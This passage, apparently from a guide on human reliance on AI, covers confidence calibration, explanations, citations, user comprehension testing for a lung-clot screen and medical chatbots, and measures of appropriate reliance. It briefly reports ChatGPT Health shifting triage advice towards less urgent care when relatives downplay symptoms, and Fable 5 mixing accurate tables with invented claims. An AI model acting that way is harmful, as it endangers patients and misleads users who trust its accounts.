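Recent models' stated confidence is not reliably calibrated and can be far off on hard tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. For the 87 conjectures that turned out to be valid tests, its average estimate was 61.7%. It settled nine (10.3%), an impressive mathematical result but far below its estimate. Including only problems with high estimates probably made the overconfidence look worse, because high estimates are more likely to be overestimates.

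The estimates were still useful for ranking. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated problems, but shouldn't expect the model to have settled most of them.

On easier tasks, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies by model. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average stated confidence of 97.8% but was right 84.3% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had an average of 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time. A reader who saw "98%" from both OpenAI's and Google's models could not have known that Google's made more than five times as many errors.

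Even if a model's stated confidence is good on average, it doesn't help people find errors when it barely varies between answers. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, reports that stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers in a harder test that involved searching financial documents. An organisation should compare a model's stated confidence with its results on the organisation's own task before displaying that confidence to users.

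### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Designers often add an explanation so that people can judge an output for themselves. There are three common types, and each can mislead.

- Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the output, such as a patch of an X-ray or an applicant's debts. They show what the model responded to, which is different from showing that the response was right. A highlight in exactly the right part of the lung can accompany the wrong diagnosis.
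- Example-based explanations show similar past cases with known outcomes. Three earlier X-rays with pneumonia look like strong evidence, but less so if the screen leaves out seven equally similar ones without it.
- Written reasoning sets out an argument in ordinary language. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have produced it afterwards. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models first gave an answer and then received an instruction to explain it, so they wrote equally fluent arguments for wrong answers.

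Researchers saw these problems before chatbots became common. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used tools that show how much each feature influences a model's predictions. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs, but seeing this made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Also in 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

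Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer. On this view, an explanation is useful if it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task. Suppose an AI reads a 40-page contract and reports a notice period of 60 days. If it explains why notice periods matter, the reader still has to search the 40 pages to check the answer. If it quotes clause 14 and links to it, the reader can check in ten seconds and can catch the error if the clause actually says 30 days.

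An experiment from the same year supports this. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes along with an AI's suggested exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because checking the answer without them took no more effort.

Quick checks work less well for claims that something is absent. If the AI's answer is that the contract contains no penalty clause, no quotation can prove it, and the reader has to search all 40 pages or trust the answer. An explanation can also mix claims that are easy to check with claims that aren't. Sánchez describes a case where Fable 5 produced accurate tables of numbers alongside invented claims about structure. A reader who checked only the numbers would have had more reason to believe the invented claims.

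Some newer designs highlight the uncertain parts of an answer to show people where to look. According to Warren and colleagues, earlier research found that this reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for recipes.

### Why a link is not a check

A citation helps only if someone opens it and the page exists, supports the claim and is accurate. Most users don't open it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) observed people using several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, yet they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high on most systems, including some whose references were less accurate.

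People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. Both results can be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten verifies some of the time. But a company that relied on the survey would overestimate how many errors its users catch.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked an answer's citations trusted the answer less. This is a correlation, and people who already had doubts were probably more likely to check. When participants checked citations that were random, they trusted those answers no more than they trusted answers without citations, which suggests that people who check can often tell when citations are random.

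The source may also have been written by another AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text. The detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. Some of those may be false alarms, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But when a reader finds the same claim on two such pages, both may be repeating the same model's mistake.

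The effort of checking also matters. If an answer has eight links and each page takes three minutes to search, checking them all takes 24 minutes, which may be longer than finding the answer without AI. The users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred short excerpts that showed exactly which passage supported a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that unfold in small steps, from an excerpt to the evidence behind it and then to the sources the cited paper relies on. With this design, participants corrected AI-written claims substantially better than with a chatbot that could discuss the papers, for about the same effort.

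### Redesigning one output

Suppose the lung-clot software described above displays "Pulmonary embolism detected. Confidence: 94%", followed by 120 words of explanation and a link to a treatment guideline. The designer has labeled the software's sensitivity as its confidence. In 1,000 scans at a hospital where 3% show a clot, the software flags about 28 of the 30 scans with a clot and about 49 of the 970 without one, so only about 37% of its flags are correct.

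| Before | After | What the change is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| "Pulmonary embolism detected" | "Possible clot: please check" | Treating a flag as a diagnosis |
| "Confidence: 94%" | "Of 100 scans flagged at this hospital, about 37 had a clot. Without the software's result, it would be 3 in 100." | Taking sensitivity for the chance of a clot, or the number for how severe the clot is |
| 120 words of explanation | An arrow to the suspected clot, with a button that opens the relevant images | Being persuaded by length, and having to search the whole scan to check the flag |
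| Link to a treatment guideline | No link until a doctor confirms the clot | Taking a general source as evidence about this patient |
| No mention of limits | "Checks for clots only. Misses about 2 in 30." | Assuming that the software has checked the rest of the scan |

The comparison with 3 in 100 is there because a busy doctor who saw only "37 in 100" might dismiss the flag as probably false, even though a 37% chance of a clot in the lung is easily high enough to justify a careful look. The line about limits should also appear on scans without a flag, because that is where a doctor is most likely to assume that everything is fine.

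The hospital has to supply the base rate and keep it up to date. If only 1% of its scans showed a clot, about 16 flags in 100 would be right, and if 10% did, about 68 would be. A vendor that shipped the "37 in 100" message to every customer would repeat the original mistake, because the figure would be wrong for hospitals with a different base rate. The hospital also has to test whether its doctors understand the new screen, and whether showing them accuracy figures changes which flags they accept.

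## Testing whether users understand what the system reports

To learn whether doctors understand its redesigned lung-clot screen, the hospital has to show them the screen and check how they interpret it, rather than measure the software again. This step is needed even when a model does very well alone, because a large experiment with medical chatbots shows how misleading that result can be.

### People with chatbots and people without

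Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

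The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's figures below come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

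| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at deciding what to do.

The exchange failed in two ways. First, users often left out information the model needed. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users gave only part of the relevant information at the start, and they mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Partly because of such omissions, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

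Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

Two GPT-4o users had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed and something a doctor would have asked about. GPT-4o advised the first user to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but the two users had given it different information.

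Poor communication explains less of the result for the course of action. The models alone got this right only 56.3% of the time, so even users who gave every detail and followed all the advice would often have chosen wrongly. The participants weren't really ill, and some may have understood a condition's relevance without writing it down. But that can't easily explain why the control group, which answered the same question, did better.

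The announcement of the results (University of Oxford, 2026) included the claim that AI isn't ready to take on the role of the physician. The experiment had no group that consulted a physician, so it supports the narrower conclusion that these chatbots helped people no more than the sources they already used.

Tests without real users would have missed the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people. Their results on each scenario were only weakly related to those of real people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.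 A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users would overestimate how well it works for real people and could fix the wrong problems.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the model in the study and that its current ones were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). This is very likely true, but GPT-4o tested without users already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the scenarios, so more medical knowledge could add little on that measure. Newer models might help users more by asking better questions or making clear which suggestion matters most, but finding out whether they do requires a test with people.

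A much larger trial in China, with 6,360 adults, could provide part of the answer. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered it as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Each participant read one of 48 scenarios and made a first guess, then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Recording the first guess is an improvement because it lets the researchers see whether the tool corrected or misled people. The registry entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

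The trial's exclusion rule may favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people in the chatbot group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. If using a chatbot leads some people to accept the first answer and stop, the rule removes many of them. The two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1, date from around the start of 2025, so the results won't settle the question for current chatbots.

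Some researchers have tested newer health chatbots without real users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies, when the patients should have gone to hospital at once. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from variations on just four scenarios. On the full set of 60 reference scenarios, ChatGPT Health's advice was acceptable 80.0% of the time, and six other recent models averaged 81.8%.

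In the same evaluation, ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario included family or friends who played down the symptoms. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (3.7 to 36.6). This result matters more for testing with people than the previous one, because real users probably do pass on remarks like "my wife thinks it's nothing", and a test that gives the model only a list of symptoms would leave them out.

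One promising design has the chatbot ask questions before it answers, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a prototype that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. Asking questions could fix the first of the two breakdowns, but ten people's preferences can't show whether it leads to better decisions.

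### Why asking users whether they understand is not a test

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an AI agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and the agents' users more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging, but users can feel prepared even if they misunderstood the agent.

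In Bean and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, but after the task they were more likely to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Researchers relying only on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that GPT-4o was a success.

People also overestimate their understanding of much simpler things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then asked them to explain step by step how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. A doctor who has seen "37 in 100" on a screen every day for a month may be just as sure of its meaning, even if she has never had to say what the 100 are.

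Self-ratings carry some information. Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment were more confident, on average, when they had chosen the right course of action. But a rating doesn't show what a person has misunderstood, so a designer who learns that doctors rate their understanding at 4 out of 5 still doesn't know which part of the screen to change.

NIST's generative AI profile recommends surveying users on how satisfied they are with AI content and how authentic they think it is. It separately recommends user testing to check whether a system's instructions are adequate. Testing would reveal instructions that users like but misread, which the surveys would miss.

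### Five things to test

In a comprehension test, users state, predict or act on what an output means. The table gives a question for each task, using the lung-clot software as the example. The 70% figure comes from a hypothetical version of the software that shows an estimate for each scan.

| What to test | Sample question | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| What the output is | "What has the software reported about this scan?" | "The patient has a clot", when the screen shows "Possible clot: please check" |
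| What it means | "The screen shows 70%. What does the 70% refer to?" | "The software is right 70% of the time" |
| What the system would do with a new case | "This scan shows a tumour but no clot. What will the software display?" | "It will flag the tumour" |
| When not to use it | "For which of these patients would you disregard the result?" | The doctor keeps the result for a child, although the maker tested the software only on adults |
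| What to do next | "There is no flag, but the patient is still short of breath. What do you do?" | "Send the patient home" |

The question about the 70% distinguishes between two meanings that are easy to confuse. If the figure is an estimate for this scan, it changes from patient to patient, and a scan at 70% deserves more urgent attention than one at 20%. If it is the software's past accuracy across all scans, every patient gets the same number, so the doctor can't use it to decide whom to look at first.

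The hospital needs all five questions because people can pass one and fail another. The apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that people who are better at predicting a model's output can be worse at noticing its large mistakes. A doctor who misreads 70% as a measure of severity will probably still examine that patient straight away, which is correct, so a test of actions alone would miss the misreading.

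For a chatbot, the test also has to cover what users enter, so participants need to write their own questions, including follow-ups. The first breakdown that Bean and colleagues found happened before the model had given any useful answer. Showing people a finished answer and asking what it means would have missed it.

### Running the test

Makers of medical devices already have to consider users who misread a display or press the wrong button. The international standard IEC 62366-1 sets out a process for finding and reducing such errors. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, gives similar advice. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the scope of both documents, but its maker could use most of the same method.

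The FDA guidance uses the term "critical task" for anything that could seriously hurt someone if a user did it wrongly or not at all. For the clot software, the hospital would start by listing the misreadings that could lead to such harm. A doctor might assume a scan without a flag is clear of all disease, dismiss a 37% chance of a clot as a false alarm, or take a blank screen for a negative result when the software has crashed. The hospital can leave out misreadings that would only cause annoyance.

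It then has to recruit people who will use the screen, including the least expert. A senior radiologist may understand it while a junior doctor on a night shift does not, so the results should be reported separately for each group. The FDA guidance advises against using the maker's own employees as participants. NIST also says that the people who run exercises to gather feedback on a model shouldn't be directly involved in developing that model.

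Paid online panels are convenient but can leave out the users whose understanding most needs testing. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with a chatbot that asks clarifying questions, all 180 participants had completed at least 200 earlier studies on the recruitment platform. About half used generative AI every day, only seven used it rarely, and the oldest was 48. Such a sample may be acceptable for research on regular users, but a company testing a health chatbot for the general public would learn nothing from it about people in their seventies.

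The tasks should resemble the job. If doctors normally have twenty seconds per scan and are interrupted every few minutes, testing them in a quiet room with unlimited time will make the screen look better than it is. Training users right before the test can have the same effect. The FDA guidance recommends leaving a gap between training and testing, since real users forget some of what they learned.

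Participants should see some outputs that are wrong, some that are uncertain and some that are missing, without a warning that mistakes are coming, because people who expect errors will search for them harder than they would on an ordinary shift. *Is That Clear?* promised participants a small bonus for careful answers but never used the word "error" in the instructions. Participants will also soon grow suspicious if half the flags are obviously false. Keeping errors rare is more realistic, but each participant then has to work through more cases.

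A comparison group can use no AI or a different version of the screen. In Bean and colleagues' study, people with chatbots chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, and the control group did just as well without them. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the chatbots, because 43% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Participants should explain the system's result in their own words after each decision, because talking through a case beforehand may make them more careful than usual. A good prompt for a doctor is "What would you tell the colleague who takes over this patient?", because it doesn't hint at the right answer.

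The hospital also has to set the scoring rules before it sees any answers. It might accept "about one flagged patient in three has a clot", reject "it's 94% certain", and decide what to do with "maybe half". Two people should score the answers separately, without knowing which screen each participant saw. If the hospital sets the rules afterwards, it will be tempted to count vague answers as correct.

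When someone fails the test, the hospital should find out why and change the screen. If several doctors read a blank screen as a negative result, a message reading "No analysis: software unavailable" will probably help more than another training session. The hospital should test the new version on different people, because the first group now knows the answers.

It also shouldn't repeat the test on an unchanged design until the design passes. If 10% of users misread a screen, there is about a 21% chance that 15 users will all read it correctly. With three attempts, the chance of at least one perfect round rises to about 50%. Development teams can run as many small rounds as they like to find problems, but they should report every attempt at the final test. IEC 62366-1 similarly distinguishes "formative" evaluation during development from "summative" evaluation at the end.

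### How many people to test

The FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. That is a reasonable number for finding common problems. If one user in five misreads the screen, a test with 15 participants has about a 96% chance of including at least one who does.

The same number is far too small to show that a dangerous misreading is rare. If the true failure rate is *p* and users fail independently, the chance that none of *n* users fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

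(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 15 users, this gives about 18%, so a hospital could watch 15 doctors read the screen correctly and still have a design that nearly one in five would misread.

| Users tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A hospital that wants to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more needs to test 59 users without a single failure. If one of the 59 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8%, and a test that allows for one failure needs 93 users to bring the limit below 5%. These numbers apply to each group separately, so testing 30 radiologists and 29 emergency doctors doesn't provide good evidence about either group.

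Giving each person more cases doesn't replace testing more people. If 15 doctors each read four scans, the hospital has 60 answers, but a doctor who mistakes the percentage for severity will probably do so all four times. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so the hospital needs to test 59 people.

Comparing two screens often takes larger groups still. If 30% of doctors misread the old screen and 15% misread the new one, the hospital would need about 120 doctors per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few hospitals can spare that many, so the software company or several hospitals together may have to run the comparison. A small test is still worth doing, as long as nobody presents 15 correct answers as proof of safety.

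### What a passed test leaves open

A test that lasts an hour can't show what people will do after six months. A doctor who correctly explained during the test that the software checks only for clots may gradually stop looking at the rest of the scan because the software is usually right about clots. The hospital could repeat a few questions during normal work, but a correct explanation wouldn't prove that the doctor still looks at the rest of the scan.

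The result also applies only to the version that people saw. An update can change how often the software flags a scan or how a chatbot phrases doubt, even if the screen looks the same. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used GPT-5 in a later experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Companies that buy a model may have as little control over when it changes as these researchers did. They can decide in advance which changes require a new test, such as a new model, a new group of users or a different range of patients.

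Some people understand an output and follow it anyway, as the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment did despite a warning about discrimination. A junior doctor may know that most flags are false but still order treatment every time, because nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with the software. That doctor could answer all five questions correctly, so the hospital would have to compare what doctors do when the software is right with what they do when it is wrong to find the problem.

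## Measuring whether people rely on the system appropriately

Suppose clot-detection software flags a scan, the doctor agrees, and the patient does have a clot. The record looks the same whether the doctor followed the software blindly or saw the clot without its help, but the difference matters the next time the software is wrong. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the doctor would have answered alone.

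### Answering twice

In the judge-advisor design, a person answers a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Psychologists first used it to study how people take advice from one another, and they called the person who decides the "judge". Researchers can tell whether the advice had any effect only when the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) builds a measure on this design. The measure counts only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both, which leaves four possible outcomes.

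| First answer | AI's advice | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Over-reliance is narrower here than in ordinary use, because it covers only people who had the right answer and gave it up. Two ratios summarise the outcomes:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

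relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans this way.

| Who is right at first | Scans | What the doctor does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 62 | Keeps the answer | 62 |
| Neither | 8 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the software | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | Keeps the answer in 4 | 4 |

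Relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Together, the doctor and the software are right on 80% of the scans, which is better than the doctor alone (72%) but worse than the software alone (82%). Following the advice corrected 14 of the doctor's errors and introduced 6, a net gain of 8. Compared with accepting every output, the doctor avoided 4 of the software's errors but rejected 6 correct outputs.

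The software made 18 errors and the doctor corrected 4 of them, so the catch rate is 22%. This is lower than relative self-reliance because it includes the 8 scans that neither the doctor nor the software got right. A hospital that wants to know how many errors reach patients needs the catch rate. Relative self-reliance measures how often doctors keep a right answer when the software contradicts it.

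### What the ratios leave out

The two ratios ignore 70 of the 100 scans, including the 8 shared errors, which harm patients as much as any other errors. Discarding so many cases also makes the ratios imprecise. For example, keeping 4 right answers out of 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%.

The ratios also can't show whether the pair does better than the doctor or the software alone. If there had been 10 scans that only the software got right and 20 that only the doctor got right, the same ratios would have produced 77 right answers. The doctor would have got 82 right working alone and the software 72, so the pair would now beat the software but not the doctor. Anyone who reports the ratios should therefore also report the counts behind them.

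Researchers often change the mix of right and wrong advice on purpose. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that could spot fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they chose reviews on which its advice was right only half the time. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, but it also means the results may not apply to an AI that is nearly always right.

The kind of error also affects reliance scores, even when the number of errors stays the same. In the dengue experiment by von Felten and colleagues, both versions of the AI gave correct advice in half the cases participants saw. With the version trained on too many dengue cases, relative AI reliance was 0.12, compared with 0.55 for the other version, and relative self-reliance was 0.75, compared with 0.58. The higher self-reliance would look like an improvement on its own, but participants were mostly ignoring the AI, and a person who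 never looks at the advice gets a perfect self-reliance score. Some of this resistance was reasonable, since the researchers had told participants that dengue was very rare.

### Separating good judgement from willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates how well people tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. Applied to advice, a hit is following right advice and a false alarm is following wrong advice. The doctor with the 100 scans has a hit rate (*H*) of 0.70 and a false alarm rate (*F*) of 0.60. The two standard measures are

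sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means that the person can't tell right advice from wrong advice. A negative criterion means that the person tends to accept advice, and a positive one means that they tend to reject it. The doctor's sensitivity is 0.27 and the criterion is −0.39, so the doctor readily accepts the software's advice and can barely tell when it is wrong.

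This calculation changes the interpretation of one of Schemmer and colleagues' results. Participants who saw no explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice only 30% of the time. Their sensitivity was therefore close to zero, and they kept their right answers mainly because they rarely switched at all. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, participants switched to wrong advice 31% of the time and to right advice 39% of the time, which suggests slightly better judgement.

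People are often reluctant to switch to an AI's answer. Across ten datasets, *Beyond AI advice* estimates that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. How to improve their decisions depends on the task. On one set of hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people only 51%, so people could have gained a lot by accepting more advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad. On a set of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, so they would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad to gain much.

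A change to the interface can raise one ratio and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that showed only the important features. They also reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to accept advice without becoming better at judging it.

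If most of an AI's advice is right, people who accept more of all its advice will score higher on a combined measure of appropriate reliance, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on acceptance did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

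Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without AI recommendations, but those with recommendations needed less evidence to answer yes. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much. In a police investigation, a shift like this could produce more false accusations without changing accuracy. But people without AI were very reluctant to answer yes, and a lower threshold would help where a missed case does more damage than a false alarm.

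### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

If an AI is right 95% of the time and nothing about a case hints at a mistake, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance therefore judges people with hindsight. To avoid this, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own judgment.

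The doctor disagreed with the software on 30 scans and followed it on 20. Guo and colleagues' method compares the doctor's score of 80 with three other scores.

- The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Here that is the software, with 82.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between the two answers on each scan. If the scans contain enough information to tell who is right every time, it is 92.
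- The third score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the software exactly as often as the doctor did. This is also 92, because the software was right on exactly 20 of the 30 scans.

The gap between the last two scores is the loss from relying too much or too little, which is zero here. Guo and colleagues call the remaining gap, from 92 down to 80, discrimination loss. The doctor followed the software the right number of times but on the wrong scans, so telling the doctor to trust it less would not fix the problem.

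That conclusion depends on how well the scans indicate whether the doctor or the software is right. If they give no indication, the best policy is to follow the software on all 30 scans and score 82, so the doctor relied on it too little. Someone who followed it on 20 of the 30 scans at random would score about 79 on average, so the doctor's 80 is unimpressive. With real data, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating every case as fully informative. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group.

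Guo and colleagues applied the method to the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

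In another re-examined experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the people's answers. There was therefore no reason to expect the participants to beat the AI. Researchers could find this out from a small pilot before paying for a full experiment.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than recording two answers for every case, but it measures an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. A doctor who distrusts the software may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Another may trust it in general but overrule it on a scan she is sure about.

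*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of them also used subjective measures, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness. The review concludes that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

Ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed the AI, but it doesn't measure whether they were right to follow it. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people with explanations followed correct advice more often than people without, but average trust was almost the same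 in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. A questionnaire can still help explain a change in behaviour, for instance if doctors report that they stopped trusting the software after an update.

Even behavioural measures are hard to compare across studies. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and another ten used an older one that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. For the doctor with the 100 scans, the older approach gives an over-reliance rate of 14 in 18, or 78%, and the newer one gives 6 in 10, or 60%. Published rates are also a poor standard for a hospital's own staff, because 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, mostly online crowd workers.

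### When the output is a page of text

These measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption often fails for language models. A model may argue for each of two options, or recommend one of them for partly bad reasons. If a user finds the model's argument for one option convincing but chooses the other, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model.

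Suppose an AI drafts a hospital discharge letter with 12 statements, two of them wrong, and leaves out the patient's allergy. The doctor corrects one wrong statement, makes a correct one wrong, and rewrites the opening paragraph for style. Recording only whether the doctor accepted or rejected the letter would miss nearly everything of interest. Counting by statement shows that the doctor caught one of the two errors and spoiled one of the ten correct statements. The missing allergy needs a separate count because there was no statement to correct.

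Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several measures for such cases, including which parts of an output people keep and how much they change the text. The amount of change is easy to calculate automatically but can be misleading. A doctor who changes "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes only one character but may save a life, while one who rewrites every sentence may still leave the wrong dose in place. The amount of editing therefore indicates how much people use a draft, but evaluators have to check the individual claims to find out whether people use it well.

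Reliance is also hard to measure in conversations, because the user may have no independent first answer. By the time a user has a firm opinion, ten earlier replies may have shaped it. Researchers can ask for the user's view before and after the conversation, but this won't show which reply changed it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking the model's influence from turn to turn and recording whether users open sources or ask follow-up questions.

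They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person over-relies if they use the model and fail to achieve what they wanted. This suits tasks such as writing a program that has to run, and it gives researchers something to measure for some choices with no single right answer. But a patient can follow excellent advice and still get worse, so one bad outcome doesn't show that the patient was wrong to follow it. Researchers would need many cases or a comparison group, and for some advice they would have to wait weeks for results.

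### Planting errors in live work

A hospital also needs to know how its doctors use the system during routine work. One way to find out is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airport security has long used a similar method. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then reveals that the image was artificial.

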